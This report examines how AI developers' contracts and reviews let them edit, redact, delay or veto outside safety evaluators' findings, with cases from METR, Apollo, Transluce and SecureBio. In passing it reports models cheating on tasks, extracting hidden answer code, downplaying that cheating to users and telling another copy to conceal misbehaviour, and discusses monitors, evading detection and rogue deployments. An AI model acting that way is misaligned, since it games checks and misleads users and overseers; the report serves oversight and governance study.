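# Who may edit AI safety evaluation findings before they reach decision makers

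## How a safety finding reaches a decision, and the ways it can be changed

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, or tends to misbehave in ways its makers did not intend, such as deceiving its users. Companies run these tests before and after they release a model. The results affect whether the release goes ahead, which safeguards come with it and what governments hear about it. Almost everyone who acts on the results reads a report, or a summary of one, instead of watching the tests. Before it reaches them, several people have had a chance to change it, including some who work for the company that built the model.

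### The people and the documents

Most testing happens inside the developer, the company that builds and releases the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says these internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. Outside evaluators, people or bodies that the developer does not employ, also test the model or review the developer's safety claims. METR, the one that comes up most often, is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. SecureBio works on biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for hacking ability, among other things. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. Embedded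 evaluators work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. The developer Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began to give a METR team this kind of access in October 2026.

The results appear mainly in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. A risk report makes a case about how much danger the developer's models pose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misbehaviour to be very low but not negligible. Two colleagues within the company and METR, an outside organisation, reviewed that report over several rounds of revision. Both sets of reviewers saw unpublished evidence, and each wrote a separate review that agreed with the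 overall risk assessment but questioned some of the argument. Risk reports often have a private and a public version. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's later report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and included in its review a summary of the cuts made for the public version.

Decision makers, meaning whoever acts on a finding, do not all read the same version of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises a fuller internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that might help attackers. The fuller report informed the company's Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation before release. A board can also request more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that its requests for more data held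 up others. Legislators may be refused the full text. When a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version of a METR report on research at Anthropic, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing secrets do not rule out showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

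### One finding, from the logs to the news

In an invented example, an outside evaluator gives a coding model 200 tasks, each ending with an automatic check of the work. In 12 runs, the check fails and the model tells the user that everything is fine. The evaluator writes that the model hid a failed check in 12 of 200 runs.

The developer can shape that sentence before anyone runs a test, by setting the evaluation's scope and limiting the evaluator's access. The scope determines which models, behaviours and dates the evaluator may examine. If the agreement does not cover honesty, the 12 runs will not take place. Access determines how much of the model, the logs and the staff's knowledge the evaluator can reach. If the developer allows only 20 runs and the true rate is 6%, the chance that all 20 look clean is 0.94^20, or about 29%. If the developer hands over the model's answers without the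 chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, the evaluator sees a false "all checks passed" and cannot tell whether the model hid something or made a mistake. This is a practical concern because, according to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, often played down its cheating or left it out when it summarised its work for users, while describing the same strategies as cheating in its reasoning.

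Even with full access, someone has to decide what counts as hiding. METR (2026) faced a similar problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded them, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. In a case like this, whoever chooses the counting rule influences the headline result more than most later editors will.

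In the invented case, the evaluator next writes the full version of the report, which is private, for the developer. It contains the 12 transcripts, a description of the developer's monitoring software, and a judgment that this software would probably miss the behaviour in ordinary use. The developer then carries out a pre-publication review, reading the evaluator's text before release to comment on it or approve it. Their agreement determines what the developer can do at this stage.

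A right to comment lets the developer object, but the evaluator decides how to respond. METR sent the four participating developers a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week ahead, as notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A right to approve wording is stronger because a passage stays out until the developer agrees to it, so the evaluator may have to negotiate over single words such as "hid". Redaction removes specific content, such as transcripts, and readers can tell that something is missing only if the evaluator marks the gap. The evaluator can partly make up for the missing content with a redaction statement, which tells readers whether that content mattered to its conclusions.

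Delaying a report until a month after a release keeps it from informing the decision to release, even if nobody edits it. A veto is the right to stop a report from being published. A nondisclosure agreement can have the same effect. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found in early pilots with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. A silent exit lets a developer leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. Every participant in METR's 2026 pilot could leave this way until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth developer joined and left.

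The effect of these powers on a finding depends on which part of the text they change. Suppose the evaluator's public draft reads: "In 12 of 200 runs the model hid a failed check. We think the developer's monitoring would miss this." An edit to the evidence cuts the count and the transcripts and leaves "in some runs". Readers still see the judgment, but they can't check it. An edit to the conclusion keeps the 12 runs but replaces the second sentence with an assurance that monitoring would catch the behaviour. A careful reader with enough of the evidence might notice the mismatch. An edit to tone keeps the figures but says that the model "did not mention" a failed check "in a small minority of runs". This kind of edit is the hardest to police because every number is still right, but it also changes the substance of the finding by removing the claim that the model concealed the failed check.

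Some edits improve a report. For example, the developer may know that a broken check caused 3 of the 12 failures, in which case the report should say 9 of 200. But someone who sees only the final version cannot tell whether an edit corrected an error or merely suited the developer.

The last way to change a finding is to write its summary, and this may matter most because far more people will read the summary than the report. In its system card, OpenAI links to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and follows the link with a paragraph labelled as OpenAI's own summary. The paragraph says that METR distrusted the measurement because of the cheating, but it gives none of the figures in hours. It also adds OpenAI's view that the behaviour may reflect improved instruction following and training for persistence. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* led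 with the jump from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Neither account is false, but their readers would worry about different things. News coverage of METR staff moving into Anthropic's offices also varied in emphasis. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) announced in its headline that the company could not silence the evaluators, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) opened with the company's authority to require redactions. In the invented case, a newspaper working from the softened text might print that independent testers had found rare reporting errors.

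### Confidentiality review and approval of conclusions

Developers have a fair reason to read reports before publication. Anthropic argues that some of the information evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. METR calls it very reasonable for developers to check that a report does not reveal such information by accident. This check is a confidentiality review, in which the developer looks for secrets and asks the evaluator to remove them. Approval of conclusions, by contrast, gives the developer a say over which judgments the evaluator may state publicly, for example that the monitoring would miss a hidden failure.

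A developer's review for confidential information can affect a safety finding's conclusions, because those conclusions can depend on that information. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR informally understood that the team was checking for confidential information and intellectual property, and it reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the invented finding, the judgment about monitoring depends on confidential details of how the monitoring works, so a developer with full control over those details also controls the judgment, whatever the review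 is called. Readers need to know what the developer could have refused to approve, and they can't learn that from its good conduct on one occasion.

An agreement can treat an evaluator's conclusions differently from the evidence behind them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for them. METR could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

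That leaves the public with a verdict and little to test it against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is a poor basis for safety standards. She argues that the science of AI loss of control is young, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and that developers rarely make claims an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. METR's own account of the October assessment gives her worry some support, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations. If competent evaluators could read the same evidence differently, a verdict alone hides how close the call was. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, takes maximum transparency as the default, partly so that regulators can compare systems and judge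 the quality of an evaluation for themselves.

### What each power does to a reader's beliefs

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to compare the damage done by different changes to a finding. Out of all the cases in which the evidence would turn up, the formula gives the share in which the belief is true.

Every number in this example is invented. Of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, so a reader who knows nothing else puts the chance of danger at 20%. The evaluator flags 80% of the unsafe models, which makes 160, and mistakenly flags 10% of the safe ones, which makes 80. The remaining 760 models get a reassuring report. Only 40 of those are unsafe, and the rule gives:

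P(unsafe | reassuring report) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

If developers rewrite half of the 240 adverse reports, chosen at random, as reassuring ones, another 80 unsafe and 40 safe models will have reassuring reports. That makes 120 unsafe models out of 880, or 13.6%, but a reader who doesn't know about the rewriting will still believe the figure is 5.3%. A board that also doesn't know, and that releases any model with less than a 10% chance of being unsafe, would release all 880 even though the true figure is above its limit. If the rewriting becomes known, it also harms developers who never altered a report, because nobody can tell which reports were altered.

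Suppose instead that developers veto half of the adverse reports. Of the 760 models with reassuring reports, 40 are unsafe, as before, so a reassuring report is as informative as it was without the veto. But 120 models now have no report, and 80 of them are unsafe. A model with a missing report therefore has a 66.7% chance of being unsafe, the same as one with a published adverse report. The chance is higher still if developers suppress the most alarming reports first. A reader who knows that an assessment took place can therefore infer the bad news, though not the details. A reader who doesn't know about the assessment still puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 20%, and one who thinks there was an even chance of an assessment puts it at only 25%. A silent exit is therefore more useful to a developer than an open veto, because it keeps readers from knowing that a report is missing.

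Redacting the evidence doesn't change these figures as long as the verdict stands, but it prevents the reader from checking the assumption that the evaluator catches 80% of unsafe models. If the evaluator catches only half, a reassuring report leaves a 12.2% chance that the model is unsafe (100 models in 820), nearly as high as when reports are rewritten. A narrow scope or limited access can cause that lower catch rate before there is any text to edit. Delay leaves the decision maker with the initial 20% estimate on the day of the decision. A remedy for one of these powers may not work against another. If evaluators announced every assessment at the start, vetoes and silent exits would lose most of their effect in this example, but rewritten reports would mislead just as much.

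## What contracts allow companies to change or block

A developer's power over an outside evaluator's report comes mostly from the agreement the two sign before testing starts. Readers need the agreement's wording to tell whether the company could have blocked a finding. OpenAI published some of its wording in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 give evaluators more freedom to publish and complain, but leave developers considerable control over the evidence.

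### The clauses OpenAI published in 2025

OpenAI calls its contract excerpts illustrative. They may come from different contracts, because the evaluator is the "Supplier" in two of them, while another uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". An evaluator bound by one clause may therefore not have signed the others.

The publication clause lets an evaluator use its own work noncommercially for research, teaching and academic publication, provided it doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written agreement. The evaluator must also submit the work for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". This requirement applies even if the evaluator removes all confidential information from a report, so it effectively gives OpenAI a veto. Because it covers any disclosure, it also seems to apply to a conference talk or a memo to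 a regulator.

Under the same clause, OpenAI's confidential information includes its non-public models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator created or discovered by using them. In the invented example, a coding model hid a failed check in 12 of 200 runs. If OpenAI had built that model and not yet released it, the transcripts, the count of 12 and the evaluator's written judgment would all be OpenAI's confidential information, even though the evaluator ran the test and wrote up the result.

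Whether a model is non-public depends on its status on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. An evaluator can therefore escape this part of the definition by waiting for the launch, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release the model. Waiting doesn't help with every version, because the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots". OpenAI gives some evaluators early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before it is finished, and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, even a harmful one. These are the most revealing kinds of access, but developers have little reason to put such versions on general sale, so the results are the most tightly restricted. Suppose an evaluator finds that a helpful-only version can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. That result reveals a lot about the underlying model's knowledge, but under this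 clause it stays confidential even after the version with safeguards goes on sale.

A separate excerpt on confidentiality covers the evaluator's work product, without mentioning release, and the terms of the agreement itself. It has the usual exceptions for information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that came from someone entitled to share it. An evaluator that signed this clause would still need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that it had needed permission to release its work, and readers can't take that requirement into account if they don't know about it. OpenAI partly fixed this by publishing the excerpts, so their wording is no longer secret, but an evaluator still couldn't reveal which of the clauses its own contract contains.

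In the excerpt with the Researcher, confidentiality ends two years after a piece of information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must keep for as long as they remain trade secrets. An evaluator who learned something about a model in November 2025 could not share it until November 2027, after the decision about whether to release the model had been made. The trade secret exception could also keep much of the information confidential for longer. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Details of how a company trains and monitors its models could meet that description for many years, and a judgment about whether the safeguards work often rests on those details.

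This excerpt is less restrictive in other respects. It exempts noncommercial research on versions of the technology that are generally available to the public, without requiring OpenAI's approval. The evaluator may also make disclosures required by law or court order, provided that it tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. It could therefore disclose a finding in response to a subpoena. The excerpt contains no similar exception for voluntarily warning a regulator, although a statute might protect such a warning.

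OpenAI says that it approves publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy" and that it tries to make publication possible. But the published clause does not restrict its approval right to these purposes. The clause lists no acceptable grounds for refusal, sets no deadline for an answer and does not require OpenAI to give reasons. The excerpt begins after an omission, so the full contract may contain such limits.

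A right to correct inaccuracies can also extend to an evaluator's conclusions, not just details such as the date of a test or the name of a model. In the hypothetical example, the evaluator judges that the developer's monitoring would miss the hidden failures. The company can sincerely call this a factual error, while the evaluator considers it the main finding. If the contract requires the company's written approval, the company's view prevails, and the public may never learn of the disagreement.

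This does not mean that OpenAI routinely blocks reports. The company cites work that METR, Apollo Research (which studies scheming, or covert misbehaviour by AI models) and the security company Irregular published after OpenAI reviewed it. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results.

Some outside work also never becomes a separate report that a developer could veto. OpenAI asks subject experts to try out a model and record their views in surveys, then describes their input in its own system cards, as it did for GPT-5. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for those it rejected. It handled the disagreement fairly openly, but it wrote the account itself.

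### Anthropic's levels of access, and what METR asks for

Anthropic's announcement of 15 October 2026 sorts outside evaluators into three levels. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the conditions at each. At the lowest level, Anthropic shares only what a narrowly defined study needs, and the evaluator must get Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain categories. The evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The top level, which only METR has, gives similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

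Anthropic therefore can't stop METR from publishing its analysis of the company's risks, incidents or safeguards. It can only require METR to remove passages that fall into one of the categories, such as those that reproduce confidential intellectual property. Under OpenAI's 2025 clauses, OpenAI could hold back a report by not answering, whereas METR's report is published by default.

The limit on Anthropic's power is weak because Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in a category. METR is protected by its right to say what level of access and information it really received. As 春夏冬 observes, outsiders depend on the evaluator to tell them whether Anthropic has cut part of a conclusion.

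Anthropic also decides what METR sees in the first place, which can keep information out of METR's findings without any redaction. It withholds customer data, communications covered by lawyer-client privilege and information about the architecture (the internal design) of its models. Anthropic says it withholds architecture details because evaluators also work with competitors, leaks would do harm, and the details usually matter little for judging risk. Where they do matter, staff can share them with explicit internal approval. For everything else, Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR must keep the work of this six-person team separate from the rest of its staff. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it presumably also prevents the team from showing redacted evidence to other METR staff for a second opinion.

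The terms announced in October did not cover all of METR's work at Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, and a review of what Anthropic's risk report said about automated research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both. This right is much broader than one limited to a short list of categories, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic had even more control over METR's 20 October review of the risk that Anthropic's models would misbehave when the stakes were high. It could veto that review or cut any part of it, because METR had taken on the work before the new arrangement.

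SecureBio's terms are closer to those older ones. In July 2026 it published a pilot review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. But Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, so it could have kept the whole review from the public if it had disliked the result. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the next review.

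An evaluator with a commercial partnership to protect might soften a report even if its contract doesn't require it to. Accenture, a consulting company, has such a partnership with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing safeguards. Anthropic says its work with every evaluator except METR is at an early stage, with less access and narrower rights to publish. It also pays for Accenture's work directly. This seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own test of independence, under which an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says that the money should eventually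 come from government or a fund with several contributors, but that neither source exists yet.

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. In its November posts, METR cites this approach for the right to publish a redaction statement, which discloses whether the developer cut anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. The statement does not restore that material, but it gives companies more reason not to ask for redactions.

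METR can probably insist on such terms more easily than a contractor could, because it relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of the leading ones. But developers do give it large amounts of free model usage. It also needs access to unreleased models and internal records, which donors couldn't supply if Anthropic or OpenAI refused.

### OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors

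OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but took the same view of the access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

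The publication terms are a clearer improvement on 2025. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The 2025 excerpts contain no similar exclusion. It will be hard to enforce, because a company that dislikes a finding can usually point to some confidential detail in the evidence for it. But it gives Apollo a standard to appeal to, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain its working conditions publicly as an essential part of the pilot, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

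Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week in June, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If there were no logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. The rule has some merit because people misremember things, evaluators mishear them, and staff may talk more freely if nobody will quote them. But it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that access to staff is supposed to provide. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may publicly say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it still can't publish the remark.

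Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of one of these agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses internally to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves each staff member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the results. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

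Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The word "request" leaves some doubt about what happens if Transluce refuses. Transluce expects that redactions could keep it from sharing the full evidence for its claims, which suggests that it doesn't regard them as optional. Disagreements go to a contact person at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and it can say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

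Transluce accepted a firmer restriction on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model but can't publish any results about it. The 2025 clauses had much the same effect because they defined work on unreleased models as confidential. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users while the released models did not, its public report could cover only the released models. The report would be accurate and reassuring, but it would leave out the more worrying evidence.

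However, the unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee. Few of the terms companies have announced do as much to get a finding to someone who can act on it. The arrangement does not give the unredacted findings to customers, legislators or the public, who would have to trust that the committee read the report and acted on it.

The other two assessments differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work proceeds, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who are to use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. A report written mainly for readers inside the company gives the public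 little, even if nobody edits it.

For all four, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Its protocols refer to "responsible disclosure periods", a computer security term for the time a manufacturer gets to fix a flaw before a researcher publishes it. Such a delay makes sense for a method of getting around a safeguard, but less so for a general judgment that the company's monitoring is weak, which attackers couldn't use directly and which might be relevant to a release the following month.

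### Google, Meta, xAI and the government institutes

Most of what is public about Google's and Meta's terms comes from METR's early 2026 pilot, which also included Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A company could have information redacted or anonymized.

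Anonymity leaves a finding and its evidence in the report but hides which company they concern. If a report says that one of four companies had a serious gap in its monitoring, a customer or regulator doesn't know which company to question, and the other three also come under some suspicion. Anonymity may still be worth accepting, since a company is more likely to admit a weakness that readers can't trace to it.

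METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It doesn't list xAI, so its account of its partnerships doesn't show what xAI would allow an outside evaluator to publish.

Surveys of the companies give only limited information about these contracts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, asked companies to name any outside organisations that had tested a model before release. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said they had tested early checkpoints of its model o3 as well as the final launch candidate. It said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". That wording leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant, and it doesn't establish what the two government institutes may publish themselves. In the form it sent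 to Anthropic later that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies not to share confidential information because it planned to publish the answers in full, so the survey is unlikely to reveal contract clauses that a company considers secret.

The government institutes can inform officials without publishing anything, so an agreement could forbid a public report and still let a minister read the whole result. It could also allow publication but restrict what the institute passes on to other agencies. We know from OpenAI's survey answer that an institute tested a model, but we can't tell from that which of these arrangements applies.

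### The rights side by side

Anthropic's terms in this comparison follow 春夏冬's account, apart from those for the assessments of 5 November.

| Agreement | Can the developer stop publication? | What else can it do? | On what grounds? | What may the evaluator say about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, excerpts published in 2025 | Yes, by withholding written approval | Review any text before any disclosure | None listed in the clause | Little, where the terms of the contract are confidential |
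| METR's pilot of early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | A company could withdraw itself | Redact or anonymise; comment on a draft a week ahead | Non-public information | Nothing about a company that withdrew early |
| Anthropic, lowest level of access | Yes, approval needed | Decide what the evaluator sees | None listed | No right listed |
| Anthropic, SecureBio's review of July 2026 and METR's of 20 October | Yes | Redact | None needed for METR's review | That Anthropic held these rights |
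| Anthropic, METR's assessments of 5 November 2026 | METR lists no such right | Redact | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic, METR's embedded team | No | Redact | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Whether a redaction was justified; what access it had |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | None announced | Request redactions and delays; decline to attest to what staff said | Confidential information, but not simply an unfavourable finding | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
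| OpenAI, Transluce | Only for results on internal-only models | Read in advance; request redactions and delays | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; what access OpenAI refused |

The newer agreements mostly let the developer redact findings rather than veto publication, and they let the evaluator discuss the redactions. This usually makes interference visible but doesn't prevent it. None of the agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic gives an evaluator a general right to publish non-public evidence if the developer objects, even when a conclusion depends on that evidence.

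A contract is a poor guide to how much a company will cut. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of 20 October or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Two weeks later, it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment. The reports' subjects may explain this difference better than the contract terms do, since Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, and the November assessment was about how AI speeds up research. Two cases are too few to be sure. A veto can also affect a report without being used, because an evaluator that knows a company can refuse a sentence might write a milder one. Readers could not detect this from the contract or a record of redactions.

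The public also sees only part of what the parties have signed. OpenAI released excerpts, Anthropic described its terms in an announcement, and Apollo Research and Transluce summarised theirs. The companies chose to disclose their terms, and the evaluators had won the right to explain theirs. An evaluator bound by a clause like OpenAI's on the secrecy of contract terms would have needed permission to publish a similar summary. The published terms are therefore probably more generous to evaluators than the unpublished ones.

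## What outside evaluators disclose about company review

A contract shows only what a developer was allowed to do to a report, so readers depend largely on the evaluator to learn what the developer actually did. The evaluator may add a note about who reviewed the text and what changed. METR has written several such notes about its work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR is frank in places, but it needs these companies' cooperation for its next assessment, and in some cases the company had to approve the note along with the rest of the text.

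### One edit to the gpt-oss review

In October 2025, METR published a summary of its advice to OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and train further to remove its safeguards or give it new skills. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried this itself to find out whether a malicious user could push the model past the danger thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

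OpenAI had kept the scope narrow, which ruled out several possible conclusions before METR wrote anything. A recommendation counted only if it improved the tests or added new ones, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also didn't ask it to consider better-funded misuse or accidents, such as a biology start-up retraining the model heavily and releasing the result for others to build on.

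METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the post for OpenAI's review and approval. METR says it changed no conclusions or takeaways after the review, and that the same was true of its earlier report on GPT-5. But it made one material edit at OpenAI's request.

The edit concerned a recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability, the level at which the framework treats it as seriously dangerous. METR had marked six recommendations as highly urgent, and this is the one it considers only partly addressed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR's draft discussion of this exchange mentioned differences between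 OpenAI's published paper on the experiments and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

OpenAI's request therefore removed evidence about the one urgent recommendation that it had not fully met. This may be a coincidence, since METR had the most reason to compare drafts where it was dissatisfied. The edit also left METR's judgment in place. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI had deleted a threshold from the paper, which would be much more troubling, or had only reworded a sentence. A rule that all drafts are confidential hides whatever a company decided to take out, even though the rule sounds neutral.

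OpenAI let METR give its own account of the outcome. In the document accompanying the model, OpenAI reported that it had incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations, whereas METR's figures by category add up to 8. The disputed recommendation on criteria probably accounts for the difference. OpenAI also let METR disclose the edit in a footnote to a post that OpenAI had the right to approve. That is to OpenAI's credit, although readers would not have seen the footnote if OpenAI had objected to it.

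### Which conclusions OpenAI could have blocked in the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that was already public. The report describes its evidence in enough detail for readers to tell roughly which findings OpenAI could have blocked.

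METR probably didn't need OpenAI's permission to report the finding that reflects worst on GPT-5.6 Sol. In METR's standard test setup, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR observed this by running a model that OpenAI was already selling or about to sell, and other researchers could look for the same behaviour.

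METR's reassuring conclusions relied more on information from OpenAI. Because of the cheating, METR didn't trust its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It therefore judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

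METR was also somewhat reassured by incidents that OpenAI had found while monitoring its internal use of the model, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these fairly obvious cases, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI had chosen to share these incidents with METR. If the same records had persuaded METR that the monitoring was failing, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion, because it would also have relied on non-public information.

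Readers who trust METR's statement that OpenAI's review changed no conclusions can take the favourable judgment as METR's own. But if METR published only test scores for a later model, readers wouldn't know whether METR had formed no opinion of the monitoring or OpenAI had blocked an unfavourable one.

METR expects this kind of evidence to become more important. It says it may become more worried if future models misbehave less visibly, because those models might have learned to evade detection. An evaluator can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release testing and needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. As models improve, more of an evaluator's conclusions will therefore depend on information the developer can keep confidential.

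The note on GPT-5.6 Sol is also less specific about edits than the one on gpt-oss. METR says it made no "other changes we considered problematic", so it may have made changes it considered harmless, but the note doesn't list any. METR also couldn't have relied on its informal understanding with OpenAI about the purpose of the review if the two had disagreed over a conclusion.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

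For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR negotiated with four developers at once and gave none of them the right to approve the public text. METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 to find out whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

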